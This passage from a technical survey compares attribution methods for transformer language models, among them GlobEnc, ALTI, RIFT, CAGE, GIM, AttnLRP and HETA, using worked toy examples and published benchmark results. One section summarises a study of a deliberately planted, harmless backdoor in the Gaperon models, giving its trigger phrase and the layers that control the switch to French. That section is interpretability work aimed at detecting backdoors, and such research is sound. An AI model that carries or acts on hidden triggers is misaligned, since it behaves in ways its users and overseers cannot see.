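Several methods keep rollout's central idea of multiplying one matrix per layer. They replace its attention weights, and the fixed half share it gives the residual stream, with better estimates of what each position takes from the others.

GlobEnc uses the length of the vector that a head adds, which is the attention weight multiplied by the transformed hidden state. It also includes the residual stream and the two layer normalizations in each layer, which rescale the vector at every position. It leaves out the direct effect of the feed-forward block, which is nonlinear and does not split into one part per token. Modarressi and colleagues compared the result with the length of the gradient-times-input vector on BERT classifiers for film reviews (SST2), logical inference between sentences (MNLI) and hate speech (HateXplain). The table gives the average rank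 correlations, all after multiplication across layers.

| Contributions in each layer | SST2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Attention weights and a fixed residual share (standard rollout) | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Vector lengths | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Vector lengths and the actual residual stream | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same, with the first normalization only | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
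| The same, with both normalizations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Most of the improvement comes from using the vector lengths and the actual residual stream. The collapse when only one normalization is included shows how fragile such a decomposition can be. The comparison is also limited because gradient times input is itself an attribution score. A high correlation shows that GlobEnc reproduces gradient scores, including any errors in them, without a backward pass.

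ALTI, from Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, also splits the output $y_i$ of an attention block into one vector $T_i(x_j)$ for each source position, plus a constant. Its creators had two objections to using vector lengths. A long vector may point away from the output, and a few components with very large values can dominate the length. ALTI therefore measures how close each vector comes to the output, using the sum of absolute differences:

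$$c_{i,j} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_i(x_j) \rVert_1\big)}{\sum_k \max\big(0,\ \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_i(x_k) \rVert_1\big)}$$

In the two-layer password model, the quotation mark's position receives 0.5 from the name and 0.05 from itself, so both vector lengths and the ALTI formula assign the name 91% of that position. Multiplying through the second layer gives the name 92% of the whole output, the same share as gradient times input, compared with 55% under attention rollout.

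Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI by deleting the highest-scoring tokens, or keeping only those, and measuring the change in the predicted probability. ALTI did better than the gradient methods on all three encoders and all four datasets they tried. The differences were small on short sentences and clearer on long reviews. These results are stronger evidence than a correlation with gradients, although deletion produces unnatural text.

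A third method, Value Zeroing (Mohebbi et al., 2023), sets one token's value vector to zero within a layer, leaves the attention weights as they were, and measures how much the output vector at another position changes.

All three methods were built for encoders. Like rollout, GlobEnc and ALTI also disregard the choice of target.

### Why adding up routes favours early tokens

Better weights don't fix another problem with rollout. Multiplying the layers' matrices adds up every route by which information could travel from a token to the answer. In a decoder, early tokens have far more routes than later ones, so they receive more credit. *RIFT* (Jin, Dong and Li, 2026) works out how strong this effect is and proposes using only the best route.

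One method treats the model as an electrical network with a node $(\ell, i)$ for each position $i$ after each layer $\ell$, where $\ell = 0$ denotes the embeddings. An edge leads from $(\ell - 1, j)$ to $(\ell, i)$ whenever $j \le i$. Its conductance $c_\ell(i,j)$ is the $(i,j)$ entry of the matrix that rollout uses for layer $\ell$, which is half averaged attention and half identity. The edge's resistance is $1/c_\ell(i,j)$, so a weak link has a high resistance.

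A route from token $s$ to the answer position $t$ has one edge per layer and can stay put or move forward, but never back. With two layers, the previous token has two routes, because the move can happen in either layer. A token two positions back has three. With $L$ layers, the number is

$$N(s,t) = \binom{t - s + L - 1}{L - 1}$$

In a model with 28 layers, the previous token has 28 routes to the answer, and a token 100 positions back has about $3 \times 10^{27}$.

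Jin and colleagues separate this effect from anything the model has learned by considering a network in which every edge has the same conductance $c$. Tokens then differ in importance only because of their positions. Their proposition gives the value of four scores in such a network. Attention flow, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced alongside rollout, treats conductances as capacities and measures how much could flow from the token to the answer. Effective conductance lets current spread over all routes, as in a circuit. RIFT's score is one divided by the total resistance of the route where that total is lowest.

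| Score | General value | Previous token, 28 layers | 100 tokens back, 28 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIFT | $c/L$ | $0.036\,c$ | $0.036\,c$ |
| Attention flow | $c(t-s+1)$ | $2c$ | $101c$ |
| Effective conductance | from $c(t-s+1)/L$ to $c(t-s+1)$ | $0.07c$ to $2c$ | $3.6c$ to $101c$ |
| Attention rollout | $c^L N(s,t)$ | $28\,c^{28}$ | $3 \times 10^{27}\,c^{28}$ |

The value for RIFT follows because every route has exactly $L$ edges and thus the same resistance. For attention flow, $t-s+1$ edges leave the source towards positions from which the answer is still reachable, so the flow can't exceed $c(t-s+1)$. It reaches that limit using routes that share no edges. Each route moves to a different position in the first layer, stays there until the last layer, and then moves to the answer. Spreading current evenly over these routes also gives the lower limit for the effective conductance. Rollout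 adds the product $c^L$ for every route, so it grows with the number of routes.

Attention in a real model is not uniform, and the weights into each position sum to one, which prevents rollout from growing this fast. The uniform network is a null case for comparison, but it came close to the measured behaviour in the two Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion parameters. Jin and colleagues computed effective conductance from local gradients between hidden states, which should reflect each layer better than attention weights do. The conductance ranking of the tokens still correlated at 0.99 and 0.98 with the uniform network's ranking, and the preference for early tokens remained.

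Finding the best route does not require checking them all. The algorithm starts at the answer position after the last layer, where the remaining resistance $B_L(t)$ is zero, and sets it to infinity for all other positions. It then moves back one layer at a time:

$$B_{\ell-1}(j) = \min_{i \ge j} \left[\frac{1}{c_\ell(i,j)} + B_\ell(i)\right]$$

For each position, the sweep picks the next step with the lowest total resistance. After the first layer, $1/B_0(s)$ is the score of token $s$, so one sweep scores every token. A sweep took 0.9 to 3.4 milliseconds per prompt on a single processor thread.

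Because resistances add up, one weak link can give a route a high total resistance. A link with conductance 0.01 adds 100 to the total, while a step that stays in place adds only 1 to 2. In practice, the score depends mainly on the strongest direct link between the token and the answer, at whichever layer gives the whole route the lowest total resistance.

RIFT does not fix the mixing error in the two-layer password model. The best routes from the name and from the quotation mark both pass through the quotation mark's position. Each route has edges of 0.5 and 0.9 and a resistance of 3.1, so the two tokens get the same score. Separating them would require the sizes of the vectors, which GlobEnc and ALTI use.

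### How well does the best route predict replacements?

Jin and colleagues tested these scores on three Qwen3 models and one Llama 3.2 model. In their synthetic tasks, the prompt contains records such as "river: M" among other text, and the model must give the letter for a key such as "river". Some tasks require looking up two records in sequence. In others, each key is repeated with a different letter, and the correct answer is the letter listed first. They also used questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, each answered by a single word from the paragraph.

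In each prompt, 12 selected tokens were each replaced twice, with different tokens of the same kind, such as an unused letter or a different filler word. The mean absolute change in the model's output was taken as the token's true effect. For the synthetic tasks, the output was measured as the logit of the answer minus the logit of an unused letter. For Wikipedia, it was the log-probability of the answer.

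The second replacement also shows how noisy the labels are. The effects of two different replacements of the same tokens had a rank correlation of only 0.59 to 0.71, depending on the dataset, so a score that predicts the effects of a single replacement should not be expected to reach a correlation of 1. Across nine datasets, RIFT's correlation was 0.52 to 0.68 with the averaged effects and 0.48 to 0.63 with the effects of a single replacement. Those single-replacement correlations are 77% to 96% of the correlation between the two replacements. Before measuring any labels in the test sets, the team had fixed how it would compare RIFT with rollout, attention flow and distance from the answer, and RIFT did better in all 27 comparisons.

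As the proposition suggests, attention flow ranked the tokens exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 Qwen3 prompts, regardless of their content. This pattern was weaker in Llama, where the correlation between a token's score and its closeness to the answer was −0.67 to −0.55. For rollout, the correlation ranged from −0.91 to −0.54 across all the datasets. The measured effects were almost unrelated to position.

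On the Wikipedia questions, RIFT gave the answer word the highest score among the 12 tokens in 55 of 64 prompts for Qwen3 and 60 of 64 for Llama. None of the three other scores ranked it first in more than 13 prompts. Replacement would also single out the answer word, so these results are close to exact hits as defined earlier, although the comparison covered only 12 tokens rather than the whole prompt.

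Much of RIFT's correlation on the synthetic tasks comes from finding the right records. A rule that marks every token in those records would reach a correlation of 0.65 to 0.70, though it uses knowledge that no attribution method has. Among the remaining tokens, RIFT correlated with the effects at only 0.19 to 0.33, but those effects were small and noisy. RIFT did better on Wikipedia, where it beat a rule that marks the answer and the words shared with the question (0.68 versus 0.61 for Qwen3, and 0.67 versus 0.60 for Llama).

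A simpler method also came fairly close to RIFT, scoring 0.03 to 0.20 lower. It uses the largest single attention weight from the answer position to a token in any layer. Its results suggest that avoiding the sum over routes matters more than exactly how each route is scored. Replacing attention weights with vector lengths, which helped a lot in GlobEnc, brought no consistent gain here and slightly lowered the results on Wikipedia.

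In 94% to 100% of prompts, the best route from the token that holds the answer stayed at that token's position and then jumped straight to the answer position. In Qwen3, 87% of the jumps on synthetic tasks happened at one layer, which was layer 20 of 28 in the smaller models. If these routes show how the information travelled, the model mostly fetched the answer from its original position and not from a copy mixed into a neighbouring token. But the routes come from attention weights alone, and the researchers did not confirm the layer's role with an intervention.

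Gradient times input correlated with the replacement effects at only 0.18 to 0.33 on the synthetic tasks, even though a gradient at the embeddings runs back through all the mixing. So correcting for mixing does not make gradients accurate on these tasks, and the remaining error must have other sources. One possible source is that a gradient measures a local slope, which may not predict the effect of replacing one letter with another.

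The results cover a narrow range of uses. The models have at most 4 billion parameters, the prompts have at most 307 tokens, and each answer is a single token. Of the 576 test prompts, 448 were synthetic. The 12 scored tokens include a disproportionate share of words that matter, which makes the task easier than picking the cause from a whole prompt. The comparison used the standard versions of rollout and attention flow, without the position corrections that other researchers have proposed for decoders.

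### The beginning-of-sequence token

In many decoders, a special token before every text marks its beginning. This token often receives a great deal of attention, a pattern called an attention sink. Arora and colleagues found that in the later layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, it also received most of the attribution for the activation of feed-forward neurons. They suspect that the attention sink is responsible, and they left the token out of their further analyses.

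The first token can't carry information about the rest of the prompt, because under a causal mask its position receives information only from itself. Its hidden states are the same for every text that begins with it, so its content can't explain why one prompt led to "Yin" and another to "Lee".

A token can affect the output by changing how much an attention head takes from other tokens. Suppose a head puts nearly all its weight on the beginning-of-sequence token by default, but moves that weight to a name when the word "password" appears. The relevance propagation in *ADAG*, like the variant in *XAI for Transformers*, treats attention weights as constants, so "password" gets no credit for redirecting the head. This can remove real causes from the highlight, particularly the framing words around an answer.

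Leaving the token out makes the highlights easier to read but hides its share of the total. If the token receives 60% and "Yin" 10%, rescaling the other scores to sum to one raises "Yin" to 25%, and a reader would overestimate how much of the output the visible tokens explain. Showing the omitted share next to the highlights would be safer.

### Causes that act through generated text

Models also pass information through the text they write. Suppose a prompt says that Ann has 3 apples and buys 2 bags of 4, and asks how many she has now. The model first writes that the bags hold 8 apples, then gives the answer 11. By then it can add the 3 to the 8 it has already written, so it no longer needs the 2 and the 4 from the prompt.

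Whether those two numbers are causes depends on the intervention. If someone changes the 4 to a 5 but keeps the 8 the model wrote, the model may well still answer 11. If the model instead redoes the intermediate step after the change, it should get 10 apples in the bags and answer 13. Scoring the prompt only at the last step is closer to the first intervention, so it can miss numbers that matter under the second.

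Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, call their solution CAGE. They apply an existing attribution method to every generated token, scoring all the tokens before it, including those that the model wrote. They set negative scores to zero and scale each set of scores to sum to one. The results form a matrix $A$, in which each row says how much one token depends directly on each earlier token. To include indirect influence, they compute

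$$Y = A(I - A)^{-1} = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots$$

The term $A$ covers direct influence, $A^2$ covers influence through one intermediate token, and so on. The sum has finitely many nonzero terms because tokens can only influence later tokens. CAGE then takes the row for the output being explained and reports its entries for the prompt tokens.

For instance, suppose a written step depends 90% on prompt token $p_1$ and 10% on $p_2$, and the answer depends 10% on $p_1$, 20% on $p_2$ and 70% on the written step. Direct influence alone ranks $p_2$ first, with 0.20 against 0.10 for $p_1$. Adding the indirect influence through the written step gives $p_1$ a total of $0.10 + 0.70 \times 0.90 = 0.73$ and $p_2$ a total of $0.20 + 0.70 \times 0.10 = 0.27$.

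Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with direct scores for five attribution methods on two Llama 3 and two Qwen3 models. They scored sentences instead of tokens to save computation. In one test, they added the line "Unrelated sentence." between the sentences of mathematical word problems and checked whether the original sentences received the credit. To measure coverage, they counted an original sentence as found if its share of the credit was within 50% of an equal split.

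Coverage rose by 40% on average, but the gain depended heavily on the attribution method. When the method replaced sentences and measured the drop in probability, coverage on the smaller Qwen3 model rose from 0.19 to 0.44. With integrated gradients, coverage rose from 0.55 to 0.64 on the smaller Llama model, hardly changed on the larger Qwen3 model, and fell slightly on the larger Llama model. The measure assumes that each sentence of a problem deserves about the same credit. But a model may use one number twice and skip another, in which case a faithful method should give unequal scores.

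The other tests replaced the highest-scoring prompt sentences one by one and measured how fast the probability of the original output fell. CAGE improved all 40 results on the word problems, by 16% on average. The average gain was 11% on long questions that need several facts and on a task that involves listing facts from the prompt. Some of these gains were negligible, such as a change from 0.185 to 0.184, and none shows that CAGE finds the right token within a sentence.

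In one example from the listing task, the prompt contained five facts, and the model listed the second, third and fifth. Direct scores for the third and fifth facts highlighted their own sources in the prompt. CAGE also highlighted the second fact, which Walker and Ewetz interpret as the model keeping track of what it has already listed. That is plausible, since a model that had not yet listed the second fact could have chosen it next. Swapping the second fact for another and letting the model write its list again would test this interpretation.

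CAGE sets negative scores to zero because, as Walker and Ewetz explain, negative values would make the propagated scores unstable and let them cancel out. But this can hide a token's influence. In the sentence about Mary and John, the second "John" helps the model by lowering the logit of "John", and CAGE would drop such a negative contribution if the target were that logit. CAGE also adds up all routes, as rollout does, so in long generated texts some tokens could gain an advantage because more routes lead through them.

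### Credit in the wrong layer

Attribution can also be wrong about depth, when it picks out a trace of the model's decision instead of the part that produced it. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, studied this in Gaperon, a family of English and French language models with a harmless, planted backdoor. When an English prompt ends with "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", the model continues in French.

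The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. They multiplied each feature's activation by the gradient of a target, which is gradient times input applied inside the model. The target was the summed logits of typical first tokens in the French continuations, minus the summed logits of six common English words.

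In the last layer of the model with 8 billion parameters, three features that responded to the trigger ranked among the 20 highest by attribution on 92%, 92% and 68% of the prompts. Two interventions then tested whether these features control the switch to French. Adding any of them to prompts without the trigger produced French in at most 3% of cases. The share of French continuations rose from 71% to 77% when all three were removed from prompts with the trigger, although it should have fallen if the features controlled the switch.

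Some features in the middle of the network did control the behaviour. At layer 15, adding one feature made the model continue in French on 89% of prompts without the trigger. Removing the selected features there cut the share of French on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%. Antoun and colleagues conclude that the last-layer features reflect an output language that earlier layers have already determined. Those features contribute to the French logits, so their high gradient scores are reasonable, but removing them would not have disabled the backdoor.

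This is one case from one late layer. The attribution explained the logits for the next token, while the interventions measured the language of up to 64 generated tokens. The scores may therefore have been accurate for the first French word but provided little information about what kept the model writing in French.

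## How do saturation and redundancy hide the cause?

A gradient method can give the token that caused the output a score near zero, even if no credit passes to other tokens. Tokens with little influence can then rank highest. Near-zero scores occur under saturation, when the output has levelled off and small changes to the cause no longer affect it. They also occur under redundancy, when the prompt contains the same information more than once.

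A single sigmoid unit can show saturation. At an input of 6, its output is 0.9975 and its slope is 0.0025, so gradient times input gives 0.015. Setting the input to zero would lower the output by 0.498, over thirty times as much. If a second input adds 0.05 to the same target, gradient times input ranks it above the first, although removing it lowers the target only a tenth as much.

Attention saturates in its own way, because the softmax weights must sum to one. Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *GIM*, derive the gradient of a target $z$ with respect to the attention logit $a_j$, the number that enters the softmax for position $j$. With $s_j$ for the resulting weight and $g_j = \partial z / \partial s_j$ for the gain per unit of weight on position $j$, it simplifies to

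$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j\Big(g_j - \sum_k s_k\, g_k\Big)$$

The bracket compares position $j$ with the weighted average of all positions. If every position with a substantial weight supplies the same information, each one equals the average and the gradient is close to zero.

### A fact stated twice

Suppose a prompt states the password twice and one attention head attends to both copies. Each copy has an attention logit of 5 and a value of 1, and a filler token has 0 for both. Each copy then gets a weight of $e^5/(2e^5 + 1) = 0.4983$ and the filler gets 0.0034, so the head outputs 0.9966.

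Masking one copy of the password shifts nearly all of its weight to the other, so the output falls only to 0.9933. Masking both reduces it to 0. If an unrelated word adds 0.01 to the target, deleting one word at a time ranks that word above both copies.

Researchers call this compensation self-repair. Earlier work had traced it to layer normalization and to components that compensate when others fail, and Edin and colleagues identified a form of it in attention. On Llama-3.2 1B, they compared the effect of removing the two largest attention logits at once with the sum of the effects of removing each alone. The joint effect was consistently larger, so the pattern occurs in real models. They measured these effects inside the attention block, without rerunning the whole model, to exclude other kinds of compensation.

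The table shows how different scores treat one copy of the password. For integrated gradients, both the logit and the value of a copy rise gradually from zero.

| Score for one copy | Result |
|---|---|
| Drop when only this copy is masked | 0.0033 |
| Gradient with respect to its attention logit | 0.0017 |
| The same gradient times the logit | 0.0084 |
| Gradient times input through its value | 0.498 |
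| Drop when zero replaces its value and the weights stay fixed | 0.498 |
| Shapley value, masking either copy or both | 0.498 |
| Integrated gradients, both copies fade in | 0.498 |
| Integrated gradients, the other copy is present throughout | 0.0099 |
| Drop when a different password replaces it (value −1, same logit) | 0.9966 |

Masking one copy of the password misses the cause, and so does taking the derivative with respect to that copy's attention logit. Integrated gradients also misses it when the baseline still contains the other copy. Gradient times input finds both copies because credit passes through the value even when none passes through the logit. Replacing one copy with a different password has the largest effect, because the new password keeps its share of the attention and the two values cancel out. A real model might resolve the contradiction differently, for instance by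 using the later statement.

Masking one copy at a time gives each a near-zero score because removing either one hardly changes the target, so neither is a cause in the sense used here. That score is right for someone who wants to know whether cutting one sentence would change the output, but dangerous for someone trying to remove a leaked password from a prompt, who could overlook both copies. Edin and colleagues defend crediting both copies with an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which two soldiers fire at a prisoner and either shot alone would kill him. Both soldiers are responsible, although stopping one shot would not have saved him. Edin and colleagues would not credit a backup component that contributes only after something else has been removed. By this rule both copies deserve credit, because both contribute before anyone intervenes.

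The small gradient distorts attribution more for words that steer attention without supplying the answer. Suppose the word "password" in the question produces the query, and both logits fall to 0 without it. The three positions then share the attention equally and the output drops to 0.667, a loss of 0.33. Gradient times input through the query gives the word only 0.017. The copies can still get credit through their values, but this word can get it only through the query.

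### Changing the gradient of the softmax

GIM, short for gradient interaction modifications, runs the model normally and changes only the backward pass, in three places.

GIM's first change is to recompute the attention weights at a temperature of 2, dividing the logits by 2 before the softmax, and take the gradient from these flatter weights. In the password example, each copy then gets a weight of 0.480 and the filler gets 0.039. The gradient for one copy's logit rises from 0.0017 to 0.0095, or to 0.019 without the chain rule's factor of one half. The entire increase comes from the filler, whose value differs from that of the copies. If the head attended only to identical copies, the gradient would be zero at any temperature. AtP*, an earlier method for scoring a model's components, also corrects the softmax gradient for large changes.

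The second change deals with layer normalization. Suppose two components write 2 and 1 in the same direction, and normalization divides their sum by its length, 3, to give 1. Without the first component, the result would still be 1, because the length would also fall to 1. GIM keeps the divisor at 3 during the backward pass, so the components get two thirds and one third of the credit.

Finally, GIM halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. This happens when it multiplies the attention weight by the value, the query by the key, and one branch of the feed-forward block by the other. For a product of 2 and 3, gradient times input assigns 6 to each factor, which adds up to twice the output. With the gradient halved, each factor gets 3, and the total equals the output.

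Edin and colleagues tested GIM on seven models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The six datasets covered yes-or-no questions, fact checking, sentiment and hate speech. Comprehensiveness is the average relative change in the output as tokens are removed one by one, starting with the highest-scoring, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the same average when the lowest-scoring tokens are removed first, so lower is better. The table gives both, in that order, for the fact-checking dataset FEVER.

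| Method | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.39 / 0.56 | 0.53 / 0.63 | 0.46 / 0.71 | 0.43 / 0.59 | 0.47 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.28 / 0.51 | 0.51 / 0.59 | 0.50 / 0.62 | 0.03 / 0.67 | 0.54 / 0.61 |
| AttnLRP | 0.60 / 0.32 | 0.75 / 0.44 | 0.65 / 0.52 | 0.61 / 0.23 | 0.68 / 0.49 |
| GIM | 0.62 / 0.26 | 0.75 / 0.39 | 0.69 / 0.51 | 0.51 / 0.31 | 0.68 / 0.41 |

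GIM performs much better than plain gradients but only slightly better than AttnLRP, and it does worse than AttnLRP on the smaller Qwen model. Freezing the normalization and halving the products already brought a substantial gain on every model. The softmax change helped further on most of them, but it sometimes hurt on the smaller Qwen model, whose gradients were about a hundred times larger than the others'. Edin and colleagues could not explain that exception. They also concede they have not shown that the softmax change helps *because* it counteracts self-repair, since a higher temperature alters the backward pass in other ways.

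These tests remove tokens cumulatively, so they work for the repeated password, where a method that ranks both copies at the top gets the full drop after two removals. But they don't check whether a method points at the right token. In the earlier two-token model, deleting the neighbour caused a drop of 0.482 and deleting the name a drop of 0.500, so a method could rank the neighbour first and score almost as well. GIM's results show that its top tokens jointly matter to the output, but not whether those tokens state the fact or introduce it.

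### What relevance propagation does at a flat point

Relevance propagation doesn't need the slope of an activation function. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) passes all the relevance of the function's output to its single input. For the saturated sigmoid, this assigns the input 0.9975, whereas gradient times input gave 0.015. The new value is more than the 0.498 by which the output falls when the input is set to zero, because a sigmoid outputs 0.5 at zero. Activation functions that output zero at zero, such as the SiLU function in many current models, don't cause this excess. Arras and colleagues note that early implementations of relevance propagation for Transformers had no rule for the feed-forward blocks.

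The softmax has several inputs, so Achtibat and colleagues approximate it with a straight line at the actual input. If $R_{s_i}$ is the relevance that arrives at attention weight $s_i$, the logit receives

$$R_{a_i} = a_i\Big(R_{s_i} - s_i \sum_j R_{s_j}\Big)$$

Any attribution that the logits do not receive goes to a constant term instead of a token. Achtibat and colleagues defend this by arguing that a softmax over $N$ positions outputs $1/N$ even when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output belongs to no input. They also found that most rules that assign all the attribution to the logits were numerically unstable.

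For the repeated password, AttnLRP splits the output of 0.9966 equally between values and attention weights. Each copy gets 0.249 through its value. Of the half that goes to the attention weights, the softmax rule assigns 0.004 to each copy's logit and the remaining 0.49 to a constant term. Both copies rank above the filler, but about half of the output is assigned to no token, and a word that only steers attention gets almost nothing. AttnLRP therefore corrects for saturation in the feed-forward blocks, but mostly not for self-repair in attention. The older variant, which treats attention weights as constants, gives each copy 0.498 and the steering word zero.

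You et al. compared the two variants on BERT, using the drop after masking each token as the reference. On the short film-review sentences of SST, the average correlation was 0.22 for AttnLRP, 0.52 for the variant with constant weights, and −0.05 for integrated gradients. Skipping the softmax helped most in the middle and later layers. You et al. attribute AttnLRP's lower correlation to its straight-line approximation, which carries little information when attention logits are large but similar, as in the password example.

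Their cumulative deletion test on IMDB, a dataset of longer reviews, measured how well each ranking separates important from unimportant tokens. AttnLRP scored 6.36 and constant weights 6.75, but the single-deletion scores themselves reached only 3.14, which is surprising because the test also works by deleting tokens. Redundancy would explain this. A long review repeats its verdict, so no single word matters much, and single deletions are a poor guide to which words matter together. You et al. suggest something similar when they explain the small gap between the two variants on IMDB by correlated words. If so, a low correlation with single deletion does not always count against a method.

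Achtibat et al. report that AttnLRP is more faithful than competing methods on Llama 2, Mixtral 8x7B, Flan-T5 and image models. You et al. describe those gains as improvements on insertion and deletion measures, which again don't test whether a method locates the token that caused the output. AttnLRP needs only one backward pass, and its memory use grows with the square root of the number of layers, according to the documentation for its software library, LXT.

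### Sending the target backwards

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, start with the direction in the last layer that raises the answer token's logit. They send this vector back through the model, with the activations frozen at their actual values, to find the direction at each layer that would have raised the same logit. A token's score is the dot product of its embedding and the vector that reaches its position.

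At every block, the method splits the vector among several routes in fixed shares. In attention, half goes through the values and a quarter each through the queries and the keys. In the feed-forward block, half goes through each of the two branches. In the gating branch, which contains the activation function, the method uses the activation's output divided by its input instead of its local slope, so a flat activation still passes credit.

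The softmax step multiplies each attention weight by the difference between that position's value and the weighted average value. For one copy of the password, the product is $0.498 \times (1 - 0.9966) = 0.0017$, the same small gradient as before. The copy still gets a score of about 0.25, nearly all of it through its value, as in AttnLRP.

Jantsch and colleagues tested the method by replacing the embeddings of either the top tokens or all the others with zeros and tracking the probability of the correct answer. Their combined score on Llama-3.1 8B is the area under the curve for zeroing the other tokens minus the area under the curve for zeroing the top tokens.

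| Method | Known 1000 (facts) | SQuAD (answer in a paragraph) | IMDb (sentiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Attention from the last token, averaged | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

Plain averaged attention does nearly as well where one span contains the answer, as in SQuAD. The lead is widest on film reviews, where many words express the same opinion, as one would expect if the method handles redundancy better. However, the comparison omits GIM and AttnLRP, whose softmax rule Jantsch and colleagues adopted.

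The method needs only one forward and one backward pass. Its run on SQuAD took 129 seconds, compared with 5,371 seconds for activation patching, which intervenes on internal states one at a time.

The token tests measure only changes in probability, but a separate test measures whether the method finds the right attention heads. Jantsch and colleagues scored all 1,024 heads on 200 sentences like the one about Mary and John, then compared the scores with the effects of patching each head. The correlation was 0.80, and the two top-20 lists shared 70% of their heads. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, which they attribute to the roughly 900 heads that have almost no effect. This is direct evidence that the method finds the right heads in one well-studied task. No comparable test covers the tokens, and they warn that accuracy may fall where components interact strongly, because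 the method ignores interactions.

### Baselines and paths

Integrated gradients was designed to avoid saturation by starting where the function is not yet flat. This works only if the path from the baseline to the input crosses the region where the output changes. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the path misses that region. Let $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 2)$, with the input at $(0, 0)$ and the baseline at $(-1, -1)$. The function is zero along the entire path, so both inputs get a score of zero, although raising $x_1$ to 2.1 would produce an output of 0.1.

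It is debatable whether this is a failure. The output is zero at both the baseline and the input, so there is no difference to explain, and completeness requires the scores to sum to zero. The case in the password table is more damaging. The output there is 0.9966, but a baseline that retains one copy leaves only 0.0099 to attribute to the other. A developer could easily create this situation by using a baseline prompt that changes only one of the two statements.

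The path can also create credit for a token that has no effect. Take a cause $c$ and a neighbour $n$, each 1 when present and 0 when absent, and let

$$f(c, n) = c\,(1 - 2n)^2$$

The output is $c$ whether the neighbour is present or not, so deletion gives the cause 1 and the neighbour 0. Shapley values agree. But integrated gradients moves both inputs together through intermediate values, and halfway along the output collapses to zero:

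$$\mathrm{IG}_c = \int_0^1 (1 - 2\alpha)^2\, d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{3}, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_n = \int_0^1 -4\alpha(1 - 2\alpha)\, d\alpha = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

The scores sum to 1, as completeness requires, and the neighbour's score is twice the cause's. All of the neighbour's score comes from half-faded embeddings that no real text contains. A language model is not trained on such embeddings, so it could respond to them in almost any way.

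Integrated gradients is correspondingly erratic on real models. In the FEVER tests of Edin and colleagues, its comprehensiveness ranged from 0.03 on the smaller Qwen model to 0.54 on the larger one. On the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model it scored 0.47, above GIM's 0.42. They used a space token as the baseline for integrated gradients and also replaced deleted tokens with spaces. This should have favoured the method, so a mismatch with the test is unlikely to explain its poor scores.

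### Do second derivatives help?

Pramanik and colleagues respond to flat gradients by adding curvature, the rate at which the gradient itself changes. Their method, HETA, gives token $i$ the score

$$M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

The gate $M_i$ is a version of attention rollout that counts only routes ending at the predicted position and includes the size of the value vectors. $S_i$ uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, to estimate the curvature of the answer's log-probability with respect to the token's embedding. $I_i$ measures how much masking the token shifts the whole distribution over next tokens. The weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 0.5. Like the gradient norm, the score is never negative.

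Curvature does not solve the problem it is meant to solve. In the ReLU example, the function is exactly flat around the input, so its second derivatives are also zero. A softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, has slope $\sigma(z)$ and curvature $\sigma(z)(1 - \sigma(z))$, which is always smaller than the slope. For the repeated password, the second derivative with respect to one copy's logit is about 0.000006, and the mixed derivative between the two logits is −0.0017. The mixed derivatives between a copy's logit and the two copies' values are much larger, at 0.25 for its own value and −0.25 for the other's. HETA would therefore rank the copies above the filler, but gradient times input already does that with much less computation.

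HETA requires considerable computation. Its masking term requires running the model once for every token, and its curvature term requires repeated products with a Hessian that is too large to store. By default, HETA uses a simplified Hessian inside overlapping windows of 512 tokens. On Llama-3.1 70B, it computes curvature only in the last six layers. Pramanik and colleagues acknowledge the higher running time and memory use, especially on long texts.

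The Soft-NC test perturbs the input according to the attribution scores and measures how much the output distribution shifts. On a task that places distracting sentences between related words such as "Japan" and "Tokyo", HETA's reported score with the 70-billion-parameter Llama was 9.9, and the best competitor's was 1.55. HETA has an advantage on this test because its masking term also measures a shift in the output distribution.

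HETA's other main test does check where attribution falls. Pramanik and colleagues built 2,000 prompts, each with a story passage, a science passage containing the answer, and a question about the science. GPT-4o and GPT-5 marked the words that support the answer, and the researchers kept the words that both marked. The score is the share of attribution on these words minus the share on the story. Across four models, HETA scored 4.25 to 5.10, the runner-up ReAgent scored 3.35 to 3.78, and integrated gradients scored −0.41 to −0.28.

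These numbers can't be on the scale that the paper defines, because the score can't exceed 1 if all shares sum to one. The science passage also always comes second, so a method that favours late tokens would do well regardless of the text. Rollout favours early tokens, so it would do badly, and it did come last on all four models. The words were marked as relevant by two other models, and these marks don't show which words changed the tested model's answer. Credit on an unmarked word in the science passage counts neither for nor against a method, so a highlight just beside the answer lowers the score far less than one in the story.

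## Do the methods find a cause that was planted?

To judge whether an attribution method highlights the right token, researchers need to know which token the model used. In ordinary text, finding this out takes an intervention for every example. Researchers can also plant the cause themselves, either by training a model to depend on a chosen token or by hiding an answer in one sentence of an otherwise irrelevant prompt. They then check which tokens the method scores highly.

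### A token that decides the label

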